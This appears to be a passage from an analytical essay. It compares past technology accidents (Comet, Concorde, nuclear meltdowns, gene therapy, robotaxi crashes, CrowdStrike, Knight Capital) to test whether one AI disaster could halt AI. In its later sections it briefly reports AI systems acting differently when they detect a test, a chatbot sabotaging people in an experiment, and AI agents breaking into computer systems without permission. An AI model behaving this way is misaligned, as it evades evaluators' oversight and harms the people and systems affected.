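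After the accidents, confidence in the Comet was at an all-time low, according to BAE Systems, and most of the redesigned Comet 2s went to the Royal Air Force instead of to airlines. Confidence in jets in general suffered less. Boeing was already well advanced with its 707 when the Comet stopped flying, according to FlightGlobal's *How the jet travel era began in earnest* (2018), and it continued the project. The Soviet Tu-104 entered airline service in September 1956. On 4 October 1958 the British airline BOAC opened the first transatlantic jet service with an improved model, the Comet 4, and Pan American followed with the 707 three weeks later.

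Boeing built 865 of its 707s, while de Havilland built 114 Comets of all models. The FAA suggests that the grounding opened the market to other manufacturers. That probably explains part of the difference, but the 707 was also far larger, and de Havilland might well have lost to it anyway. Airlines in Argentina, Mexico, Egypt and Kuwait still bought the later Comets, according to BAE Systems' *de Havilland DH.106 Comet 3 and 4*. Within five years of the Naples crash, people were crossing the Atlantic in a later Comet with much the same shape.

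### Concorde

Concorde, the British-French supersonic airliner, had carried passengers since 1976 without a fatal accident. On 25 July 2000 an Air France Concorde crashed just after leaving Paris for New York, killing all 109 people aboard and four on the ground, according to *Accident to the Concorde registered F-BTSC operated by Air France*, a summary by the French investigators, BEA.

The cause of the Concorde crash was clear within months. A tyre burst after running over a strip of titanium on the runway, and pieces of it struck the wing and ruptured a fuel tank. Fuel poured out at 100 litres a second and caught fire. The remedy included stronger tyres, armoured cables and more than 100 tough liners inside each aircraft's tanks, which would cut such a leak to about half a litre a second (FlightGlobal, 2001). British Airways spent £17 million on the safety work and committed another £14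 million to new interiors, which strongly suggests that it did not expect to retire the aircraft soon.

Air France and British Airways resumed Concorde passenger flights on 7 November 2001. Air France's first flight was sold out, according to the Associated Press's *Concorde returns to service today* (2001). British Airways filled more than 70 per cent of its transatlantic seats in the first weeks, and reportedly needed only 40 per cent to break even. These passengers knew about the crash and paid a very high fare to fly in the same type of aircraft. Some may have been enthusiasts who wanted to be on the first flights, so lasting demand was probably lower than these early figures suggest.

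On 10 April 2003 the two airlines announced that they would retire Concorde that year. British Airways gave commercial reasons, citing falling revenue and rising maintenance costs (Breaking Travel News, *Concorde*, 2003). FlightGlobal reported that Airbus, which had become responsible for supplying parts, forecast maintenance costs £40 million higher than the airlines had expected, and that Air France's maintenance bill had risen by 72 per cent. Every new requirement was expensive because the fleet was so small. A reinforced cockpit door, which airlines needed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, cost as little as $25,000 for a Boeing and $300,000 for a Concorde.

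The accident did matter. Air France's chief executive, Jean-Cyril Spinetta, said that Concorde had made money until the crash and lost it ever since. The airline's Concordes had been flying about half full, and only a fifth full after the Iraq war began in March 2003. FLYER (2003), a British aviation magazine, reported that passenger numbers had never recovered from the crash. But Concorde returned to service only eight weeks after the September 2001 attacks, and British Airways put the fall in demand for premium travel at 37 per cent, so the figures don't show how much of the decline was due to fear of Concorde and how much to a general slump in expensive tickets. The fifteen months on the ground may have done more damage than fear, because regular customers had time to get used to ordinary aircraft.

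Virgin Atlantic was considering taking over the British Concordes for £1 each. But according to the enthusiasts' site Heritage Concorde, Airbus thought Concorde should stop flying for good and was unwilling to pass the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness to another company. One manufacturer could therefore end supersonic travel, much as one American cabinet secretary had kept the last Zeppelin from flying passengers.

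Before the crash, the airlines had predicted another 10 to 15 years of service for Concorde, although FLYER gives 2007 as the expected retirement date. So the crash and the slump together shortened its service by between four and twelve years. Its makers had built the last one in 1979, and no company had a successor ready.

### Three Mile Island and the reactors nobody ordered

AI executives themselves compare AI to nuclear power. US orders for new reactors had collapsed before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979, according to yearly figures in the *Annual Energy Review 2003* from the Energy Information Administration, the US government's energy statistics agency. Even so, the accident is usually blamed for stopping nuclear power in the United States. Nobody has traced a death to it, yet no American utility began building a new reactor for about thirty years afterwards.

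| Years | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Reactors able to operate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–1973 | 124 | 7 | 42 |
| 1974–1978 | 41 | 46 | 70 |
| 1979–1983 | 0 | 54 | 81 |
| 1984–1988 | 0 | 13 | 109 |

Twenty-eight of the 41 orders in the second period came in 1974, and utilities ordered only two reactors in 1978. They cancelled almost as many reactors in the five years before 1979 as in the five years that began with the accident.

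*Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (Koomey and Hultman, 2011) attributes the collapse mostly to money. Demand for electricity grew by about 7 per cent a year until the oil crisis of 1973, and by around 3 per cent a year afterwards. Utilities like to have 15 to 20 per cent more capacity than peak demand, but by 1975 they had 35 per cent more. Interest rates reached about 20 per cent around 1980, which is ruinous for a business that borrows for a decade before it sells anything. Builders had also started work on some reactors with as little as a tenth of the design finished. Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*, written soon after the accident, reported that construction costs had more than doubled and the average building time had grown from seven years in 1970 to twelve.

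Koomey and Hultman concede that the accident led to stricter rules, which raised the cost of some unfinished plants, and hurt the industry's credibility for a long time. They point out that France, Germany and Britain also had rising costs and delays without an accident of this kind.

Poberejsky and Gex (2024) defend the traditional view in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, arguing that the accident turned the public against nuclear power, halted the growth of the American fleet and stifled innovation, when the country had been aiming for 1,000 plants by 2000. But the fleet grew from 69 reactors at the end of 1979 to a peak of 112 in 1990, and nuclear output more than doubled between 1978 and 1990, as utilities finished plants they had ordered earlier. The target of 1,000 was already out of reach by 1978, when utilities were cancelling more reactors than they ordered. The accident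 may still have prevented a later recovery in orders, which the yearly figures can't rule out. Nobody ordered a reactor in the 1980s or 1990s, even though interest rates eventually fell and demand kept growing. By then, however, utilities also had a large surplus to use up and cheaper ways to add capacity.

### Chernobyl

The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 was far worse. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, and United Nations agencies later estimated that radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed. The explosion contaminated 3,110 square kilometres badly enough to require evacuation, according to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016). Yet the Soviet authorities restarted the plant's three other reactors, and the last ran until December 2000.

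*Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) used data from 31 countries for 1965 to 2009 to measure how accidents affected the reactor capacity under construction. It found no worldwide effect from Three Mile Island and a clear negative one from Chernobyl, which wore off in some regions after ten to thirty years. An earlier study by Fuhrmann, which Csereklyei cites, did find an effect from Three Mile Island. Countries responded differently. Italians voted in a 1987 referendum that led to the closure of all four of their plants. Finland halted its plans but was building again by 2005. Sweden decided after Three Mile Island to give up nuclear power by 2010, but it then allowed new plants to open and still runs reactors today.

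Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, counted operating reactors in 34 countries and found that the average country added between 0.3 and 0.7 fewer reactors a year after Chernobyl. The drop was much larger in democracies. They think that the fossil-fuel industry took advantage of the public's fear. Members of the US Congress who received more money from fossil-fuel companies were more likely to vote against nuclear power after the accident, but not before it. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power.

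This study's evidence on lobbying is stronger than the rest. A reactor took about ten years to build, so the number opening in the late 1980s depended largely on orders from the 1970s, and no reactor had been ordered in the United States since 1978. Makarin and colleagues write that the American fleet stopped growing after Chernobyl, but according to official figures it grew from 101 reactors at the end of 1986 to 112 four years later. Csereklyei's measure, capacity under construction, responds sooner when plans change, and it also suggests that Chernobyl had a real effect.

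The lobbying matters for Wooldridge's fourth link, the step from lost confidence to lost permission. Public alarm after an accident fades unless someone has a reason to keep using it. Companies that sell a substitute have an obvious reason, as coal and gas companies did because they could offer the same electricity.

Others doubt that fear explains the slowdown at all. A study of the 70 largest countries, summarised by Lund University's environmental economics institute, the IIIEE, found that nearly every rich or large country with fast-growing electricity demand had adopted nuclear power by the end of the 1980s, except a few with huge fossil-fuel reserves. By the 1990s, no such countries were left to adopt it. That would explain why nuclear power stopped spreading to new countries, but not why countries that already had it stopped adding more.

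### Germany and Japan after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The radiation killed nobody at the time, but officials attribute more than 2,000 later deaths in the prefecture to evacuation and displacement.

Germany, 9,000 kilometres away, had 17 reactors. It had decided in 2000 to phase them out, but a later government extended their lives only months before the tsunami. Within days of the disaster, that government reversed itself. It shut eight reactors almost at once and passed a law to close the rest, and the last three stopped in April 2023. Makarin and colleagues cite research that found the closures led to more burning of fossil fuels, at a social cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

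After the accident at Fukushima Daiichi, Japan shut all 54 of its reactors for inspection. None were running from September 2013 to August 2015. Utilities have since restarted some under stricter rules and scrapped about twenty. In January 2026 Tokyo Electric, which had run Fukushima Daiichi, restarted a reactor at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant. It was the fifteenth reactor to restart in Japan and the company's first.

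Csereklyei had expected an accident to do the most lasting damage in the country where it happened. Fukushima had the opposite effect, at least on policy, as Germany ended nuclear power while Japan only interrupted it. Germany had a strong anti-nuclear movement, an existing plan to phase out nuclear power, large coal mines and neighbours to trade electricity with. Japan imports nearly all its fuel, so each idle reactor meant buying more gas from abroad.

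Nuclear capacity worldwide has continued to rise since Chernobyl, but more slowly (GZERO Media, 2026). American utilities operated 94 reactors in 2024, still the largest fleet in the world (Dalton, 2025). The two newest, at Vogtle in Georgia, opened in 2023 and 2024, years late and billions of dollars over budget. China now has 57 reactors, as many as France, and is building more than any other country. Belgium repealed its nuclear phase-out law in 2025. At Three Mile Island, the reactor next to the damaged one ran until 2019 and closed because it was losing money. In 2024 its owner agreed to reopen it and sell the electricity to Microsoft for data centres.

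In most countries, the accidents did far more to stop the building of new reactors than to shut down existing ones. A working reactor has customers who need its electricity and owners who have already paid for it, while a planned reactor has neither and can be cancelled because of delay alone.

### Gene therapy

Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Arizona, had a rare genetic disorder that kept his liver from clearing ammonia from his blood. He controlled it fairly well with drugs and a strict diet. In September 1999 he volunteered for a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Doctors there injected him with a modified cold virus carrying a working copy of the gene he lacked. His immune system reacted violently to the virus, and he died four days later, on 17 September.

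This case fits Wooldridge's first link best of the four. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that the researchers had treated Gelsinger even though his ammonia level was above the trial's limit, and had not properly reported side effects in earlier volunteers. The consent form he signed did not mention that monkeys had died after receiving high doses of a similar virus. James Wilson, who directed the university's gene therapy institute, had founded a company that stood to profit from the research, and he and the university both held shares in it. In January 2000 the FDA halted all the institute's trials in patients.

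Gene therapy suffered a second setback soon after. Doctors in Paris had used it to treat children born without a working immune system, and this was the field's first clear success until some of the children developed leukaemia. The virus used to deliver the new gene had inserted it next to one that can cause cancer. In January 2003 the FDA suspended 27 American trials that used similar viruses.

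Investors and drug companies largely lost interest for several years, but researchers kept working on the viruses, which had caused the problem. Many turned to a milder family, the adeno-associated viruses, and Wilson's own laboratory found some of the most useful ones. China approved a gene therapy for cancer in 2003, and the European Union approved one for a rare metabolic disease in 2012. In December 2017 the FDA approved Luxturna, which treats an inherited form of blindness and grew partly out of research at the University of Pennsylvania. The FDA approved a treatment for spinal muscular atrophy, a wasting disease that kills infants, in 2019 and one for sickle cell disease in 2023.

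Gene therapy survived Gelsinger's death, although an observer in 2004 could reasonably have called it the field's Hindenburg moment. The United States approved its first gene therapy for an inherited disease eighteen years after he died. The people who wanted gene therapy had good reason to wait, because medicine offered little else for their illnesses.

More recent deaths have had a narrower effect. In 2025 two teenage boys died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys, a gene therapy for muscular dystrophy. The FDA asked the manufacturer to stop shipping it and later restricted its use, but other companies' gene therapies stayed on the market.

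### Studies that do not start from famous cases

Some economists have avoided picking only memorable disasters by studying every accident of a certain kind or comparing an affected industry with similar ones.

Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998) studied airline share prices after crashes. The crashed airline's closest competitors should gain if passengers switch airlines, but every airline should lose if people fly less. They measured how much each airline's routes overlapped with those of the crashed airline, and found evidence of both reactions. Some of the damage from a crash spreads to the whole industry, as Wooldridge's third link requires, but competitors also gain some of the crashed airline's business. Share prices reflect only what investors expected in the days after a crash, and commercial aviation has survived every crash.

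Galasso and Luo (2020), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, studied how manufacturers responded to a scare over CT scanners, which use X-rays to build up a picture of the body. In late 2009 American newspapers reported that hospitals had given patients far too much radiation during scans. One hospital in Los Angeles had given more than 200 people about eight times the intended dose. In a column for VoxEU, the two economists explain that fear might shrink the market and discourage research, or it might make hospitals willing to pay more for safer machines. Judging by patents and regulatory approvals, the second effect was stronger. Manufacturers developed more technology to reduce radiation and brought out more new products. They did so even though, according to Galasso and Luo's *Online Appendices*, the FDA became much slower to approve radiation devices than other devices.

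The CT scandal was a serious failure that received heavy coverage, but CT scanning remained in use. The case is useful partly because hardly anyone outside medicine remembers it, so a list of notorious accidents would leave it out.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Was there a substitute? | How many suppliers? | Could anyone identify and fix the fault? | Who decided to stop? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
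| Passenger airships (1937) | Liners at once; aeroplanes from 1939 | One company | Cause never proved; helium would have removed the fire risk | The company, then the US interior secretary, who refused helium | No ocean service since |
| Comet (1954) | Propeller aircraft, then other jets | One for the Comet, several for jets | Yes, within a year | The airline and the British government | Comet lost the market; jet travel took over |
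| Nuclear power (1979, 1986, 2011) | Coal and gas, later wind and solar | Several, in many countries | Largely, at rising cost | Utilities in the US; the government in Germany; voters in Italy | Most reactors kept running; new building slowed or stopped in many countries |
| Gene therapy (1999) | Often none | Many laboratories and companies | Yes, but it took more than a decade | The FDA, for particular trials | Approved treatments from 2003; first US approval for an inherited disease in 2017 |
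| Concorde (2000) | Slower airliners | One manufacturer, two airlines | Yes, within 15 months | The two airlines, with Airbus | Returned for two years, then ended for good |

Airships and Concorde are the two that disappeared. Each depended on a single manufacturer and a tiny fleet, and each was an expensive way to make journeys that people could make by other means. A few people could end either of them within weeks. Jets and gene therapy had many organisations working on them, so when one failed or had to stop, others continued with a better design. Concorde's engineers fixed its fault and it still went out of service, so whether a fault could be fixed seems to have mattered less than one might expect.

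None of the four later cases is a clear example of a Hindenburg moment. Concorde comes close, but it flew paying passengers again after the crash, and it was finally retired as much because of maintenance bills as because of the crash. Italy's nuclear industry is perhaps a better example, because one foreign disaster led to a vote that closed every plant in the country, and none has reopened. But the industry lost permission to operate only in Italy, and nuclear power survived elsewhere.

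This pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. If each of the four middle columns is treated as a yes or no, there are sixteen possible combinations, and five cases can cover at most five of them. The features also tend to occur together. A technology with one supplier usually has few customers and thin profits, so we can't tell from Concorde's history which of these was decisive. The answers also depend on judgement. An ordinary airliner is a substitute for Concorde only for someone willing to spend twice as long in the air, and a person who already knows that Concorde failed will be inclined to count it as one.

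Because the list includes only famous accidents, it is biased in both directions. It omits accidents like the CT scandal, which the technology survived without much fuss, so accidents look more likely to end a technology than they are. It also omits inventions that an early accident ended before most people had heard of them, which has the opposite effect. Nobody knows how many of either kind there have been. A proper test would start with every serious accident in, say, a fifty-year period and follow each technology for decades alongside similar ones that had no accident. The studies of nuclear plants, airlines and scanners do something like this for one industry at a time, and an accident didn't end the technology in any of the three.

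## How likely the imagined failures are, and what followed similar ones

AI is too new for there to be decades of evidence on what follows its worst accident. But each of the three failures Wooldridge imagined resembles something that has already happened to a company, and what followed is documented. Whether AI is heading for such a failure depends on the first two steps of his argument, that commercial pressure brings under-tested products to market and that a vivid failure follows.

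### Release pressure and testing

Wooldridge called a Hindenburg moment for AI "very plausible", according to The Guardian's *Warning AI race to market raises risk of Hindenburg-style disaster* (2026). He said that the easily bypassed guardrails on AI chatbots showed companies putting commercial incentives ahead of cautious development and testing.

Some statements by AI companies support him. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, welcomed the competition and wrote that his company would "pull up some releases". That April, OpenAI revised its safety rules to say it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That month, the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to examine OpenAI's newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4 two years earlier.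 OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster.

By mid-2026 other companies had loosened their promises too. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to early June. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to danger limits, and that some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. The best overall grade was a C+, for Anthropic, and three companies failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). On risk assessment, which includes testing, no company scored above C+ and four got an F. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and one of the graders, Stuart Russell, is a prominent critic of the AI race, so harsh marks are unsurprising. The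 weakened pledges are better evidence than the marks, because anyone can compare the old and new versions.

Testing has still improved. The index credits OpenAI with a broader set of tests and more use of outside testers. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards before releasing new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build weapons. They also found that reliable testing had become harder, since models can more often tell a test from real use and may behave differently in each. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, concludes that work on responsible AI is growing but not keeping pace with deployment.

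Fear of a disaster also pushes companies towards caution. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one expert expects developers to want to avoid "an AI Three Mile Island" because of the backlash, though another predicts that firms will release models even when they privately think outsized harm is probable. If executives take Wooldridge's warning seriously, they have a reason to test more, which makes the warning less likely to come true. But a careful company pays the full cost of its own testing and can still suffer when a careless rival damages AI's reputation.

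All this supports the first link for chatbots and the models behind them. It supports it much less for cars, because the companies' tests mostly measure whether a general-purpose model could help someone do something terrible, rather than whether a driving program will recognise a closed lane.

### Two robotaxi accidents

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, early enough to stop, but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object or a bicycle. Each time, it discarded her previous positions, so it never predicted that she would walk into the car's path. Uber's engineers had not allowed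 for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

The software detected the coming collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Its response was then delayed by one second, because engineers had added a pause to stop false alarms from causing sudden braking. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. The operator in the driver's seat, whose job was to step in, had been streaming a television show on her phone.

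The investigators named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators. A few months earlier, the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Wooldridge's first link fits this accident fairly well, although Uber was still testing the car and had not put it on sale.

Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash. In surveys by the motoring organisation AAA, the share of American drivers afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63 per cent in late 2017 to 73 per cent the following spring. Uber resumed testing on a small scale that December, and two years later it handed its self-driving division to another company, Aurora, along with a $400 million investment. But less than nine months after Herzberg's death, Google's sister company Waymo opened a paid robotaxi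 service in the Phoenix suburbs, including Tempe, where the crash happened. The cars had a human at the wheel at first.

General Motors' subsidiary Cruise fared worse after an accident that it did not start. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. The car stopped, but its software mistook the collision for a knock on the side and followed its rule for minor accidents by pulling over to the kerb. It dragged the woman, who was underneath, about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

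California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. The DMV said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety by first showing officials a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed that, but later admitted filing a false report with federal regulators and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. It stopped driverless operations nationwide, recalled 950 cars, lost its chief executive and dismissed about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024 General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, gave up on robotaxis, citing the time and money they would need and growing competition.

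The main competitor was Waymo, which kept driving in San Francisco throughout. In March 2024, just over four months after suspending Cruise, California allowed Waymo to expand to Los Angeles. Officials evidently distinguished between the two companies, and Cruise's lack of candour made that easier. If Cruise had shown officials the whole video immediately, they would have had to base their decision on the accident alone, and other driverless cars might have faced closer scrutiny.

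### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day and its highest monthly total in the state, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. By June its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities:

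| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Someone was seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Someone was injured | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |

In the first row, Waymo had about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The company made these calculations itself, but it used crash reports that it has to file with federal regulators. A peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), made a similar comparison after 56.7 million miles. The figures are too small to show much about deaths. Americans have a little more than one road death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had only about three over the distance the first row covers. The human figures also exclude freeways, where Waymo had problems.

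Waymo stopped freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, filed a recall in June, and began returning to freeways at the end of July. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer swerved in front to hold it back. Video of the encounter circulated widely, Potter writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 11 November California's DMV barred the cars from the state's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere but kept driving on city streets.

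Two recalls followed, each covering all 4,488 vehicles. One was for cars that didn't stay stopped when police signalled by hand, a problem Waymo had already corrected. The other was for closed freeway lanes, and at the end of November the only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts 11 such incidents since the start of October, none of which caused a collision. Federal regulators are also examining an earlier fix for cars that drove past stopped school buses. They found that most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for having the corrected software fully in place, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

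This is the best evidence outside the chatbot companies for Wooldridge's first link. Waymo put cars back on freeways before it had solved the construction-zone problem, and its school-bus fix apparently didn't work well enough. It has strong reasons to grow quickly. Investors value it at $126 billion, while the division of its parent company, Alphabet, that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). That doesn't prove that money caused the early return, since a company can also bring back a faulty product because it sincerely believes the fault is gone.

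The trouble has done little to reduce use so far. California rides averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, when the freeway service was mostly suspended, and rose to 357,000 a week in September. The summer dip is weak evidence of fear, since people may have ridden less because the faster routes were unavailable.

### One driver in thousands of cars

One company's robotaxis all run the same software, so a faulty update puts the same fault in every car that installs it. If the fault appears only in certain conditions, such as rain, every car that meets those conditions may go wrong in the same way. On a wet morning, that could be hundreds of cars within an hour.

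Companies reduce this danger by releasing updates in stages. They try an update in simulation and then in cars with a trained driver aboard, install it in a small part of the fleet, and extend it to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. How much this helps depends on how often the fault appears. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter, or about 360,000 a day. An update that caused one crash every 10,000 miles would cause about 36 crashes on the first day if it went to all those cars at once. If it went to 1 per cent of them for a week, it would cause two or three, and the chance of at least one crash to alert the engineers would be 92 per cent.

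A rarer fault would probably get through the trial. If the update caused one crash every million miles, the week's trial would have only about a 2.5 per cent chance of revealing it, and the full fleet would then crash about once every three days. Those crashes would be serious, but they would be spread over weeks and look less like the *Hindenburg*. A fault would be most likely to produce Wooldridge's disaster if it stayed hidden during the trial and something outside the cars then triggered it everywhere at once.

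Outside events have already stopped whole fleets of self-driving cars. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put traffic signals out, and Waymo's 800 to 1,000 cars there blocked roads and got in the way of emergency vehicles. Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, calls this probably the closest parallel to a larger failure in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 March 2026. That evening more than 100 Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the technology company Baidu, stopped at once, some on elevated roads, and trapped passengers for up to two hours. They did not pull over, and some stood in the middle lane of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports from online videos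 that other vehicles hit a few of them, but the police knew of no injuries.

Baidu's outage in Wuhan is the closest real event to the bad update that Wooldridge fears. Within weeks the Chinese government stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars anywhere in the country. No robotaxi company could enlarge its fleet, start new tests or move into another city. The order also applied to Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide, whose shares fell, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). So one company's failure led to restrictions on a whole industry, as the third and fourth links require.

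China was allowing permits again by late July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*), and in August Baidu's cars returned to some outlying districts of Wuhan. The company had still not explained the cause of the failure in early September, according to a Chinese news report, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The police mentioned only a "system failure", while the news report mentioned a fault in the cloud, the remote computers that the cars depend on. The driving software may have worked as designed by stopping the cars when it lost contact with those computers.

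Nobody died in the Wuhan failure, so we can't infer from it how China would have responded to mass deaths. It does suggest that another mass stoppage is quite likely, and a failure that kills many people much less so. Engineers design these cars to stop when something seems wrong, so a general breakdown tends to cause a traffic jam. Many cars would crash at once only if the software failed without detecting a problem, as when Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes. Mass deaths become easier to imagine as fleets grow and return to freeways.

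### Grounded airlines

The nearest precedent for Wooldridge's second failure was a faulty software update, and no AI was at fault. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells a program called Falcon that watches computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a small file to help Falcon recognise a new kind of attack. The file made Falcon look for 21 pieces of information when it had only 20, and Falcon crashed trying to read the missing one. Falcon runs in the innermost part of Windows, where a crash stops the whole computer, and many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

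CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had disabled about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. These were less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but they included many in airlines, hospitals and banks. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines cancelled more than 5,000 flights that day, nearly 5 per cent of those scheduled worldwide. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and estimated its losses at $500 million.

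This was an ordinary, avoidable software fault. CrowdStrike released new versions of the Falcon program in stages, but it sent files like this one to every customer at once. A fault in its automatic checker let the file through. The company has since started releasing these files in stages too.

CrowdStrike's shares lost more than a third of their value in about two weeks, then passed their old price early the next year. Its revenue for the financial year ending in January 2025 rose by 29 per cent, to almost $4 billion, and it kept about 97 per cent of its subscription business. Replacing a security program on thousands of computers is slow and risky, and customers still had to protect themselves from attackers. Airlines kept using computers, and passengers were back on the same airlines within days.

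Wooldridge had an AI-driven attack in mind. Unlike an accident, an attack would be timed to do the most damage, and no staged release would limit it. AI has also made attackers more capable. An AI agent finished in the top 5 per cent of teams in a major hacking competition in 2025, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). But after an attack, the public could blame criminals or a foreign government, and airlines would probably buy more AI to defend themselves. Such an attack seems at least as likely as a deadly car update and considerably less likely to turn people against AI.

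### A company ruined in 45 minutes

For his third imagined failure, Wooldridge referred to Barings, the London bank that collapsed in 1995 after one trader in Singapore lost £827 million. Knight Capital is a closer match because a computer program did the trading. In 2012 Knight handled more than a tenth of all trading in American shares, and that summer it was preparing its systems for a new service at the New York Stock Exchange.

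A technician copied the new program to seven of Knight's eight servers but missed the eighth. The program reused an old setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server received customers' orders and started Power Peg. The function was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares, but years earlier Knight had moved the code that kept count, so the server kept sending orders.

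Knight's staff could not find the cause. They removed the new program from the seven servers where it was working properly, which started Power Peg on those too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 companies' shares. Knight lost over $460 million. Before the market opened, the system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them.

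This too was an ordinary software fault. Power Peg did not learn from data or make any judgement that could be called intelligent. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, fined Knight $12 million and found that it had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation. After the fault, Knight's shares fell by about three-quarters in two days. A group of investors rescued the company with $400 million the following week, and a rival trading firm, Getco, took it over in 2013.

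There is no well-known case from 2026 or earlier of an AI system's decision ruining a large company. AI agents have caused smaller problems for businesses, and a company that lets one trade or move money without limits could suffer sudden losses like Knight's. The safeguards are old, such as a cap on losses and a switch that stops all orders. Knight lacked an adequate version of either, so the main danger is that companies will forget to apply them to a new kind of software.

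### The end of a firm and the end of a technology

Knight lost its independence, but automated trading continued on the afternoon of its failure. Robotaxi rides increased after Uber and Cruise gave up their robotaxis. One failure can ruin a firm because it has limited money and a single reputation. Its customers usually still want what it sold, and if a competitor can supply it, they take their business there. Former employees often take their knowledge to other firms.

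A firm's failure could end a technology under two conditions. One is that nobody else supplies it, as with the Zeppelin company. American robotaxis are closer to this than they were in 2023, since Waymo now dominates the business and has no rival of similar size to take over its riders. General-purpose AI is much further from it, since several large American companies and a number of Chinese ones sell similar models.

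The other condition is that the authorities treat all suppliers alike. California punished Cruise but let Waymo expand, whereas China stopped every robotaxi company from growing after Baidu's cars froze. The authorities may have responded differently because the faults were different. Cruise's officials had hidden something, which was a reason to distrust Cruise in particular. When a fleet stops because of its remote computers, there is reason to doubt any fleet that depends on such computers.

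The public may react more strongly to an AI disaster than it did to the CrowdStrike and Knight failures. Few people trust or distrust software as a whole, so they blamed the companies. But many do view AI that way, and in experiments by Manoli and colleagues, one chatbot's sabotage made people more suspicious of AIs in general. If an AI system had written CrowdStrike's faulty file, the same cancelled flights might have started an argument about AI.

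## What AI's public failures have done to opinion and use so far

By December 2026, AI systems had failed in public often enough to partly test Wooldridge's third link, that a vivid failure destroys confidence in the whole technology, and his fourth, that the loss of confidence stops its use. Families had blamed chatbots for several suicides, an image generator had publicly altered photos on a social network to undress strangers, and AI agents had broken into computer systems without permission.

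None of these failures was a filmed disaster that killed many people at once, so a mild public response to them is only weak evidence that the response to such a disaster would be mild. But heavily reported failures should at least have pushed opinion and use in the direction Wooldridge predicts. The best evidence would be polls that asked similar people the same question shortly before and after each event, but hardly any polls were taken at the right time.

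### Deaths linked to chatbots

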